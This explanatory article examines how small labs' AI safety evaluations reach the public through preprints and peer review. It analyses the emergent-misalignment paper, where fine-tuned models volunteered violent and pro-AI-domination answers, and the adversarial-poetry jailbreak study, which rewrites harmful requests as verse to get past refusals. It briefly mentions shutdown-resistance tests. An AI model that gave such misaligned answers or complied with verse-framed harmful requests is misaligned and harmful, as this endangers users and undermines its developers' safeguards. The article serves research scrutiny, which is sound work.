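# Peer review, preprints and the credibility of AI safety evaluations by small independent labs

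## Who tests AI models, and how their findings reach the public

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build the models run these tests, as do many outside groups, from small charities to government institutes. Much of what the public hears about weaknesses in AI models comes from the smaller outside groups, often before any independent specialist has checked it.

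Most of the models tested are large language models, which take in text and produce text in reply. They are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as for help with building a weapon, and often add filters. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or finish a long programming task alone. Others test conduct, such as whether a model complies with an instruction to shut down. Still others test these safeguards, usually with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block.

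*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) includes a harmless stand-in for a jailbreak poem. Its six lines describe a baker's secret oven and end by asking how to make a layered cake. A version that asked about a forbidden process instead would be a jailbreak if a model answered it after refusing the same question in plain prose.

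The term "universal jailbreak" has two meanings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, use it for a jailbreak that works across many kinds of harmful request. Other authors use it for one that works on many different models. The poetry researchers tested for both.

A jailbreak test normally produces an attack success rate, which is the percentage of test prompts whose answers count as unsafe. A single study can produce tens of thousands of answers, so researchers often use another language model, called a judge model, to decide which ones are unsafe.

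### How the evaluators make a living

Anyone with an account and some patience can test a model, so testers vary widely. It helps to group them by who funds them.

Some testers are non-profits. METR, in Berkeley, California, is known for measuring how long a task AI systems can finish on their own. It relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies or gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Some of its work also needs their cooperation. METR's *Why donate?* lists among the organization's achievements a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside AI companies go rogue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the study. FAR.AI, a non-profit led by Adam Gleave, tests models for many of the large developers before release. Palisade Research, also a non-profit, has tested whether models interfere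 with attempts to switch them off.

Other evaluators sell AI security products or services. Mindgard, a British company, sells security testing for AI systems. Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, sells products that protect AI applications, and its AI security team publishes attacks on models. When firms like these find that models are easy to break, they give customers a reason to buy what they sell. Their findings may well be correct, but they have a reason to look for weaknesses and less reason to publish reports on models that withstand attack.

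University researchers rely on salaries and grants, and their careers depend on getting papers accepted by journals and conferences, so they have more reason than a company to submit their findings for peer review. The distinction between university and company research is not always clear. The poetry study came from Icaro Lab, which belongs to the company DexAI. Of its ten authors, seven listed the company's lab as an affiliation and seven listed Sapienza University of Rome, with four listing both. A newspaper could accurately call them university researchers or AI company staff, and readers would get different impressions from each description.

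Governments also test AI models, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These bodies are publicly funded and test some models before release under agreements with the developers. They have nothing to sell, but they answer to political leaders and, like the non-profits, need the developers' goodwill to get early access.

### From experiment to headline

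Suppose a lab of four people notices that a way of wording requests gets past the safeguards of several well-known models. They write a few hundred test prompts, send them to the models through the same paid interfaces that any customer uses, use a judge model to label the answers, and calculate an attack success rate. Nobody has to approve the experiment, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies.

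Now the four have to decide whom to tell first. They can write to the companies and hold back publication until there is a fix or an agreed period runs out, a practice that security researchers call coordinated disclosure. What comes back varies a great deal. Gleave has personal contacts at many of the developers, and in his experience they listen, dispute how serious the flaw is, and guarantee nothing. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, emailed evidence of a universal jailbreak to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in October 2025 and got an automated reply. (Both men are campaigning for better reporting channels, so this is one side of the story.)

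The lab then writes up its findings. A blog post on its own site or a press release needs no outside check. The more scholarly option is a preprint, a paper that its authors make public before peer review or without it. In AI research, that usually means posting it on arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a free online repository that became an independent non-profit in July 2026 after 25 years at Cornell University.

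Reporters may find the preprint themselves, but a lab that wants attention can write to a few of them, perhaps with an early copy. A reporter on deadline asks the companies for comment. A company that first hears of the finding this way has had no time to check it either, and may send a general statement about its commitment to safety or not reply. The headline may well be about "chatbots", even though the finding covered only certain prompts on certain versions of certain models, as counted by one judge.

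A reviewed paper may follow months later. In peer review, outside specialists read the paper for a journal or conference, ask for changes, and advise the editors to accept or reject it. It is hard to say in general how much this changes a paper. The Russian newspaper Взгляд, in *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), relayed a report by the journal Nature on a comparison of some 73,000 biomedical preprints with their reviewed versions. The main conclusions changed substantially in only about 10% of cases, and they became more cautious more often than more confident. But the comparison covered only abstracts, and only preprints that a journal later accepted, so it left out papers that were never accepted or never submitted. A lab whose preprint has already made the news may see little need to submit it for review.

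### What arXiv checks

A preprint looks like a scientific paper, with an abstract and references, and a reader unfamiliar with arXiv could easily assume that a paper posted there has been approved.

Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in their subjects briefly check papers before arXiv posts them. They look at whether a paper is in the right category and is likely to interest professional researchers. They can reject work that they find unoriginal, plagiarised or dishonest about its data. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes up. On its page *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv describes a typical day's work as ten papers in about ten minutes, and adds that moderators "are not referees". At a minute per paper, they don't have time to rerun the experiment or read the models' answers to see whether the judge model labelled them sensibly.

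arXiv has tightened its rules several times since the autumn of 2025, mainly because language models have made papers so cheap to produce. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The section for artificial intelligence, where many safety evaluations land, grew more than sixfold over the same two years, as the Russian-language outlet The Insider (2026) reported.

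The first change applied only to computer science. On 31 October 2025, in *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that the section would take review articles (surveys of other people's work) and position papers (arguments for a point of view) only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. The technology site The Decoder noted that ordinary research papers stayed exempt. It is a little odd that a paper announcing a jailbreak against 25 models can appear there without peer review, while an essay arguing that companies should fix jailbreaks faster cannot.

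Until 21 January 2026, an email address at a reputable research institution was enough for a first submission to arXiv. Since then, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, as the science journalist Nicola Kim Jones (2026) explained. This might be a real hurdle for a small lab with no academic contacts. An endorsement is still little evidence that a paper is sound, because endorsers vouch that the author belongs in the field and arXiv does not expect them to read the paper in detail or verify that it is correct.

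Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and a member of arXiv's moderation team, announced on social media on 14 May that arXiv would ban authors for one year if their papers contain clear evidence that they never checked what a language model had written for them (Maruccia, 2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that do not exist, or a chatbot's leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich wrote in the post, which 404 Media quoted, that in such cases "we can't trust anything in the paper." After the ban, arXiv may ask the author for work that has already passed peer review. Typically three such papers lift the restriction, arXiv's scientific director Steinn Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026). Specialists in research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's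 *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. Boboris described the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Each paper counts only against the person who uploads it. Co-authors can therefore take turns, as the astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) pointed out, and a lab with ten authors could still submit twenty papers a month.

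These rules are sensible for a repository overwhelmed with submissions, and they probably keep out some junk. But they cover who is submitting, how often, and whether the prose shows signs of neglect. An evaluation can have real authors and flawless references and still rely on a judge model that labels harmless answers unsafe, or on a few prompts that the authors picked because they worked. A moderator who has only a minute to look at a paper is unlikely to spot either problem.

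### Why evaluators don't wait for the referees

The main reason is that journals are slow. Scientific American reported, in an article on arXiv's growth, that authors often wait six months or more for a traditional journal to publish a paper, whereas it typically appears on arXiv within a day. By the time a journal publishes an evaluation, the models it tested may be out of date. Bisconti and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 in a preprint of November 2025, and by the following autumn both companies had moved on to later generations. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. Even the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes every week, remarked in *AI #192* (2026) that the announcement largely invalidated his reading of Argon's safety documents.

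A warning about a model is also most useful while people are still using it. If a flaw is real, waiting six months to report it leaves customers exposed and the developer under less pressure to fix it. This is a good reason not to wait for a journal, but a weaker reason to skip a week's review by two outside specialists, which a small lab could arrange and still publish in time.

Preprint use also depends on a field's habits. Preprints are an old custom in physics. In a 2021–2022 survey, about 65% of physicists and astronomers planned to post most of their future papers as preprints, against fewer than 10% of medical researchers, according to Nature figures relayed by Взгляд. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, explained that physicists can be relaxed about preprints because a crazy theory of cosmology does no lasting damage if it gets out. In medicine there is more concern, and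 nearly 45% of biomedical researchers said in March 2026 that they worried about preprints spreading poor work and misinformation. AI safety researchers adopted publishing habits like those in physics, but their findings are often closer to medical ones, because they may lead a company to withdraw a product or a government to step in well before anyone has reviewed the paper.

Someone who reads that researchers have broken the safeguards of every major chatbot cannot wait for peer review before deciding what to believe. Review may take half a year, if the authors seek it at all, and by then the companies may have replaced the models.

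## What peer review added to the emergent misalignment paper

Emergent misalignment is one safety finding that went from a preprint to a leading journal. The journal published the referees' reports, so anyone can read what the referees asked for and what they got.

In February 2025 a group led by Jan Betley posted a preprint, *Emergent Misalignment*, which reported that training a chatbot to write insecure code made it give harmful answers about quite different subjects. A version passed review at a machine-learning conference, ICML, that year. Nature received a manuscript on 18 April 2025, accepted it on 19 November and published it online on 14 January 2026, under the title *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). Two of the nine authors, Betley and Owain Evans, work at Truthful AI, a small non-profit in Berkeley.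 Most of the others are at universities. OpenAI, whose models the group tested, gave the group free computing credits.

### The experiment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which a user asked for code and the reply contained a security hole that nobody pointed out. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, as expected.

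When the researchers asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some of its answers recommended violence, praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers asked eight such questions many times and used GPT-4o as a judge to score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. They discarded incoherent answers and counted any score below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini hardly showed the effect.

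The control conditions are the best part of the study. A model trained on secure code stayed harmless, so coding practice alone does not cause the problem. Broad misalignment also didn't appear when the training data contained the same insecure code but users had openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code itself. They also compared their models with ones that had been taught in other ways to comply with harmful requests. Those models didn't volunteer harm in reply to innocent questions, whereas the insecure-code models did, while still refusing most openly harmful requests.

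### Other labs got there before Nature did

By the end of June 2025, five months before Nature accepted the paper, several groups had found the same effect with other training data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, whose preprint the Nature paper summarises, found misalignment rates of up to 40% in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. Betley and Evans co-wrote some of the other follow-up studies that the paper cites, so those studies provide weaker independent confirmation.

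The most informative replication came from OpenAI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result with a stricter judge and 44 questions, and read samples of the worst answers themselves. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of wrong advice produced misalignment, and correct advice on the same subjects did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice proposed robbing a bank.

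OpenAI's researchers also proposed that the training strengthens a "toxic persona" the model had already learned from earlier data. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, some of which people can interpret. One feature responds strongly to quotations from villains and other morally dubious characters. When the researchers turned it up in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they turned it down in the misaligned models, those answers became rarer. The misalignment also looked easy to repair, since OpenAI reported in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) that training on 120 examples of secure code brought measured misalignment back to 0%.

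Nobody outside OpenAI could have done this work on GPT-4o, because the company keeps the model's internals private. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to like the conclusion that a damaged model is easy to fix. Still, it confirmed an embarrassing result about its own product and reported limits to the effect. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned, and wrong answers written by humans caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The study later also passed peer review and appeared at the ICLR conference as Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026).

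### What the referees asked for

Nature's *Peer Review File* contains two rounds of reports and replies. It lists three referees, but Referee 3 reviewed jointly with one of the others, so there are two sets of opinions. Referee 1 found the result surprising and important, asked for a clearer account of the hypotheses, and recommended acceptance in the second round. Referee 2 thought it original but "of questionable significance" and made a long list of demands.

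Some of those demands clearly improved the paper. The manuscript described a second experiment, in which the group trained GPT-4o to continue number sequences. They had generated the sequences by telling a model to be evil, then removed that instruction from the training data. Numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often. This training also produced misaligned answers, especially to questions formatted like the training data. Referee 2 wanted the experiment moved to an appendix unless the group added controls. So the group trained models on numbers generated with a harmless instruction or with no instruction, and found almost no misalignment. These controls took little work and tested an obvious alternative explanation, that training on any number sequences would cause misalignment. The experiment became the first new result in the published article.

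Referee 2 also suspected that the effect depended on a high "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The group ran GPT-4o at lower temperatures and the effect persisted. They also added results for GPT-4.1 and defined their error bars in the captions, not just in a footnote.

The sharpest exchange was about novelty. Earlier research had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity governs whether it refuses requests, so Referee 2 argued that it was unsurprising if narrow training undid refusal everywhere. The authors replied that the referee had conflated complying with a harmful request and producing harm when nobody asked for it, and that their comparison with the compliant models had already shown the difference. I think most readers of the data would agree that the authors were right, but a specialist had misread the manuscript, and a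 general reader would have been even more likely to misread it. The authors draw the distinction early and plainly in the published introduction.

The group refused other requests. Referee 2 called the phrase "emergent misalignment" hype, because "emergence" has an established meaning in the study of complex systems. The authors first answered that later papers had already adopted the name, so changing it would be impractical. When this did not persuade the referee, they defended the term in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, arguing that AI researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The phrase is not in the Nature title but remains in the abstract, which suggests that a popular preprint can establish a term before referees review it.

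They also declined to test defences, and they did not run experiments on other kinds of training data, which had been Referee 2's main demand. They raised the demand for these experiments with the editor, who agreed that they could cite the follow-up studies instead. The journal's review therefore relied partly on other preprints, although Referee 2 had objected that such studies were not peer reviewed.

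The referee had less success with the numbers. The group had chosen its eight main questions after seeing which ones drew interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was 6%, compared with 20% on the main eight. Referee 2 noticed the drop and asked for a larger test. The authors replied that the exact size of the effect mattered little, since they only meant to show that it exists. That is a fair defence of the finding, but the published abstract still quotes the highest figure available, "as many as 50% of cases".

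Referee 2, one of the two main reviewers, ended their second report with "substantial reservations" and four conditions for changing their mind, including tests of defences and a rigorous analysis of the mechanism. The authors partly met some of these conditions. Nature accepted the paper, and the review file contains no further report from Referee 2. The paper's acceptance therefore does not show that both main reviewers were convinced.

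### What got past them

Referees can judge a design, spot a missing control or object to an inflated claim from the manuscript alone, but they rarely repeat the work. In the first round, Referee 2 wrote, "We have not tried to run the code." In the second, Referee 3 reported that the code "is available and runs". That is a stronger check, but still much weaker than fine-tuning the models again and scoring thousands of answers.

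None of the reviewers' reports mentions rescoring any answers or the wording of the judge's instructions. The group had told the judge that they were worried the model might be harmful and did not want to miss any harmful cases, which could easily push a borderline score down. It took another lab to rule out the wording as the explanation for the effect, which OpenAI still found when it used a stricter judge.

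Two rounds of review and Nature's editing missed a small citation error, which suggests that references get little checking. The article's statement on code says that several follow-up works replicated the effect, but it cites the group's own earlier paper and a 2023 study of reasoning by analogy, published before anyone had described the effect. Replications do appear elsewhere in the reference list, so this is probably a numbering error, and it doesn't affect the finding.

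From tests on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, Betley and colleagues concluded that simple measures such as stopping the training early would not prevent emergent misalignment. Four months after their paper was published, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reported that stopping early often does prevent it. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, twice each. Only two models, both very large, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. In five of these seven misaligned runs, stopping before the misalignment appeared would have kept at least 90% of the coding skill. When trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early never worked that well.

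Their preprint also has flaws. Its table lists seven models that never showed the effect, but the text gives the number as six. A referee might have caught this discrepancy. Still, the preprint reports tests of far more models than the Nature paper does, and the results make the general claim against early stopping hard to defend.

Two papers also cast doubt on OpenAI's report that the misalignment is easy to repair. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. One model passed the standard test almost perfectly but gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled its original coding tasks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment in a single Qwen model and at first also saw a rapid recovery, but much of it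 disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones.

Several of these later studies took up questions that Referee 2 had raised. One was what the models' original training text could reveal about the effect, which the authors had left for future work. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activates the relevant features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports OpenAI's explanation, although the cause is still disputed.

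The referee's complaint about measurement has also held up. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies still use the original method, and that the misalignment rates they report depend on the choice of questions, judge and cut-off score. Using 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, the researchers found that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. The effect is well established, at least in some large models, but the overall rate alone is a poor measure of how bad it is.

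### How much a verdict depends on luck

Referees disagreed about the emergent misalignment paper, and such disagreement is normal. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and NeurIPS, one of the largest, has twice measured how consistent its decisions are.

In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, set up two committees and gave 166 papers to both. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. That sounds tolerable until one remembers that each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers. Out of every 100, each took about 22, and only nine or so were the same. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted would have failed with the other. (If both committees had drawn lots, they would have disagreed about 35%.)

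NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, when it was receiving more than five times as many submissions as it had the first time. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported disagreement on 23% of papers and estimated that a second round of reviewing would change about half of the accepted list. Decisions had already been very noisy in the first experiment, and the conference's growth had not made them noticeably noisier.

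Cortes and Lawrence later looked up what had become of the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, the reviewers' scores did not predict how often other researchers went on to cite them. Among rejected papers, which had mostly come out elsewhere or not at all, the scores did predict citations. Their conclusion, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), was that the process had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. (Citations are a crude measure of quality, but nobody has a much better one.)

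Reviewers' workload has grown since then. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, and some reviewers now use language models to write their reviews. In November 2025, Nature reported an estimate by Pangram Labs that language models had written about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 in full. Two months later another company, GPTZero, said it had found at least 100 invented citations in about 50 accepted NeurIPS papers. Both companies sell software that detects machine-written text, so they profit when people worry about it. GPTZero's claim is easier to verify, because anyone can check whether a reference exists. An invented reference does not make a paper's results wrong, as the NeurIPS organisers pointed out, but it does mean that the reviewers never looked it up.

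Replication did far more than peer review to make the emergent misalignment finding credible. Nature published the paper 11 months after the preprint, and by then OpenAI had already reproduced the result, extended it and proposed a cause. This gives some support to the view that peer review is too slow and too random to matter for safety findings.

Few papers get as much outside scrutiny as the emergent misalignment paper. It had a startling result, careful controls and public data, and some of the best-equipped labs in the world followed up on it. Most evaluations by small groups are never replicated, and criticism of them often appears on social media, where authors can ignore it. An author who wants to publish in a journal has to respond to the referees, even if only to explain why a requested change isn't needed. For an ordinary jailbreak preprint, referees may be the only people who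 ask for a missing control.

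## The Icaro Lab poetry study

The main claim of the Icaro Lab poetry study is that chatbots that refuse a harmful request in prose will often comply when the request is written in verse. Bisconti and colleagues posted the preprint in November 2025 and have revised it twice, most recently in January 2026. It has no published referee reports, and no journal or conference appears to have accepted it, but its tables are detailed enough for a patient reader to do some of the checking a referee would do.

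### The experiment

The researchers ran two tests. For the first, they wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, each containing a request that a safe model should refuse. Eight concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, six concerned hacking, three concerned manipulating people, and three concerned AI systems escaping human control.

The second test used AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI. The researchers took 1,200 prompts, 100 in each of 12 categories such as hate, privacy and violent crime, and had a language model turn them into verse. They compared the models' answers to the verse with their answers to the original prose, which served as a control and made this test much better than the first.

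Both tests covered 25 models from nine providers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta. Each model got each prompt once, under the provider's default safety settings and with no follow-up message. This produced 500 answers to the poems and about 60,000 to the benchmark prompts. Three judge models labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and people settled the cases the judges could not. People also labelled 600 of the answers to check the judges, producing 2,100 labels in all.

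### The results

The models gave unsafe answers to the 20 poems 62% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on all 20, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, failed on none. On the benchmark, the average attack success rate was 8.08% in prose and 43.07% in verse. Here are the percentages for nine of the models, and for all 25 together:

| Model | 20 poems | Benchmark in verse | Benchmark in prose |
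|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 66.73 | 10.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 95 | 71.94 | 7.52 |
| Qwen3-Max | 90 | 55.44 | 2.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 9.69 | 2.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35 | 5.45 | 2.01 |
| Grok 4 | 35 | 34.40 | 16.04 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 6.14 | 1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 0.60 | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 1.47 | 0.82 |
| All 25 models | 62 | 43.07 | 8.08 |

The effect varied widely by provider. Verse raised the unsafe rate of DeepSeek's models by 62 percentage points and Google's by 57, but OpenAI's by only seven and Anthropic's by three. The effect varied less by type of harm, ranging from 25 points for sexual content to 45 for privacy, so no single topic accounts for the average increase.

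The averages are right, too. The 25 rows for the poems average exactly 62%, or 310 unsafe answers out of 500, and the benchmark averages match their rows to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### Where the text and the tables disagree

The paper's text is much less reliable than its tables. According to the abstract, verse produced attack success rates "up to 18 times higher" than prose. The figure is up to three times in the introduction and fivefold in the analysis. The overall ratio is 5.3.

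The figure of 18 seems to come from one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose rate rose nearly 19-fold, from 2.93% to 55.44%. "Up to" makes the claim defensible, but these ratios depend heavily on how low a model's rate starts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has the second-highest ratio, about 11, yet it answered more than 90% of the verse prompts safely. The figure of three times is wrong on any reading, because 19 of the 25 models exceed it.

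The authors also write that Claude models gave unsafe answers to 45–55% of the poems, but their table lists rates of 45%, 35% and 10% for the three Claude models. The range may come from misreading Claude Sonnet 4.5's results, 45% unsafe and 55% safe, as two attack success rates. In the lab's sequel, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), the poems' average attack success rate against Anthropic's models is below 35%, which fits the table but not the text.

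Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception to the claim that the effect "holds uniformly". It gave about seven unsafe answers to verse, compared with about 27 to prose. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three of eight openly available models, which gave fewer unsafe answers under known attacks than without them. One possible reason, the paper suggests, is that a model may refuse a prompt because it looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Such a model would presumably refuse some harmless poems as well.

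The paper also has several smaller inaccuracies. It says that 13 models exceeded 70% on the poems and five stayed below 35%, but its table shows 12 and four. It concludes that models are either robust or almost completely vulnerable, although nine of the 25 lie between 35% and 70%. It gives GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 as examples of resistant "flagship" models, but they are the smallest in their families.

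The Icaro Lab researchers also compare verse with the jailbreaks that MLCommons engineered for an earlier benchmark. They describe the two effects as closely similar in one passage and the effect of verse as significantly larger in the next. They give the MLCommons increase as roughly 10% to 20%, but the figures in their table are 20.11% to 39.93%. They acknowledge that the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

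The weakest claim is about model size. Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models consistently refuse more often than larger ones from the same provider, and they offer three explanations for this pattern, but there is very little evidence for it. It does appear in the GPT-5 family, although the three models, from largest to smallest, gave only two, one and no unsafe answers to the poems. It reverses for OpenAI's two open models. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, gave unsafe answers to 65% of the poems and 23% of the verse prompts, against 50% and 9% for gpt-oss-120b. The lab's follow-up study, which used stories instead of poems, found no substantial effect of size.

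None of these errors affects the main comparison. Without the mistaken sentences, the preprint would still report that verse made most of the 25 models much less safe. The authors would have to drop the word "universal", at least in the sense of working on every model, because seven of the 25 gave unsafe answers to fewer than one verse prompt in ten. But all ten authors missed these errors over three versions, so readers can reasonably wonder whether they took more care with the data that nobody else can see.

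### The 62% has no control

A more serious problem is that the study's results tables for the 20 hand-written poems contain no prose baseline, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 310 unsafe answers the models would have given to the same requests in plain words.

The selection of the poems is also a concern. In a table caption, the researchers call them the "Top 20 manually curated jailbreak prompts", which suggests they chose from a larger set. If they kept the poems that worked best, the 62% success rate is probably too high for poems in general.

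A later study, mostly by the same people, gives some idea of what a baseline might have shown. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) gave 20 pairs of poems and prose equivalents to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and labelled the answers by hand. Seven of the answers to verse were unsafe (35%), as were six of the answers to prose (30%), so the verse rate alone could have overstated the effect of poetry. However, 20 pairs on one model cannot settle much, and these may not be the same 20 poems as in the earlier study, although they cover the same four kinds of risk.

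On the converted benchmark, the same model's results were consistent with the original study: it gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of the prose prompts and 46.92% of the verse prompts. The case for the poetry effect therefore depends almost entirely on the 1,200 converted prompts.

Unfortunately, the 62% figure was easier to quote. It is the only result in the summary of *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

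The benchmark figures do have a baseline, but they depend on the judge models. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that such judges tend to label too many answers unsafe, as Maple and colleagues also found. Bisconti and colleagues nevertheless argue that their rates are probably a lower bound, because they judged conservatively. That would follow only if their caution outweighed the judges' bias. Still, judge error alone could hardly explain the difference between 8% and 43%, unless the judges made far more mistakes on answers to verse than on answers to prose.

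### Is it really the verse?

In the abstract, the authors conclude that "stylistic variation alone" can get past safeguards. João Queiroz, who works on the arts and linguistics at the Federal University of Juiz de Fora in Brazil, questioned this within weeks. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, accepts the result as impressive but points out that the researchers treated poetry as a single thing. They did not vary metre, rhyme or imagery separately, so the models might have been reacting to complexity or novelty and not to verse as such. He also notes that they tested only English and Italian. (Another of his complaints, that there are no detailed results by model or kind of risk, is not true of the current version, which has both.)

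Bisconti and colleagues concede that they did not isolate the cause. The result surprised them, according to DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025). The lab's explanation, which Queiroz quotes, is that safety training sets alarms in certain regions of a model's internal map of meanings, and a poem may take a route that avoids them. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

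Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find the cause. Using 30 pairs of prompts, they removed poetic features from the verse and added them to the prose, one at a time and in combination. Changing a single feature altered the safety label in about 16% of cases, and no feature was necessary or sufficient. Where adding rhyme seemed to matter, the researchers traced the change to other wording that had changed with it. The verse prompts were also 3.3 times as long as the prose ones on average. The researchers' use of "style" therefore includes wording and length, so attributing the effect to style "alone" is too strong.

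The researchers also examined Qwen3-14B's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. A simple classifier could use these weights to tell verse from prose almost perfectly, but it was much worse at predicting which prompts would get unsafe answers, although still better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model processes verse differently from prose, in a way that has little to do with whether it detects the harm. Its failures therefore do not seem to come from mistaking poems for prose.

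*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an outside check, though it included no poems. The team took 370 harmful requests and reworded each as a paraphrase, in Chinese, in a mixture of Chinese and English, and as an indirect question. They sent the originals and the reworded versions to five models, including two from the poetry study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

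The unsafe rates did not jump when the requests were reworded, as would be expected if any unfamiliar wording were enough to defeat the safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the original requests, 14.3% of the paraphrases and between 6.5% and 7.8% of the other three forms. Gemini 2.5 Flash's unsafe rate stayed level or fell. The only statistically significant increase across all the models and rewordings was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese.

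Results for individual requests varied more across the five forms than the averages did. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27.8% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one form, nearly twice the rate for the original wording. This supports the Italian team's broader point that testing only one phrasing of each request can make a model look safer than it is, but not the idea that changing the style will generally get a model to answer unsafely.

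Verse may have an effect that translation and paraphrase do not, or the two teams may have got different results because they used different requests and judges. Zhou and colleagues also cut answers off after 256 tokens (roughly 200 words of English), which may have hidden some harm that came later. Researchers could find out by adding verse to that experiment as a sixth form, but nobody seems to have done so.

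Icaro Lab's later work makes poetry look less special. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on AILuminate prompts rewritten in five other literary or scholarly styles. The unsafe rate rose from 3.84% for the original prompts to between 36.8% and 64.7%, depending on the style. But the rewrites changed the task as well as the language, so this benchmark cannot isolate the effect of style either.

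### The charge of marketing

David Gerard, who writes the blog Pivot to AI, attacked the preprint on 24 November 2025. In the title of his post, he told people not to cite it and called it "chatbot-made marketing 'science'". A reader of security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog also quoted Gerard's description of it as an advert "shaped a bit like a paper".

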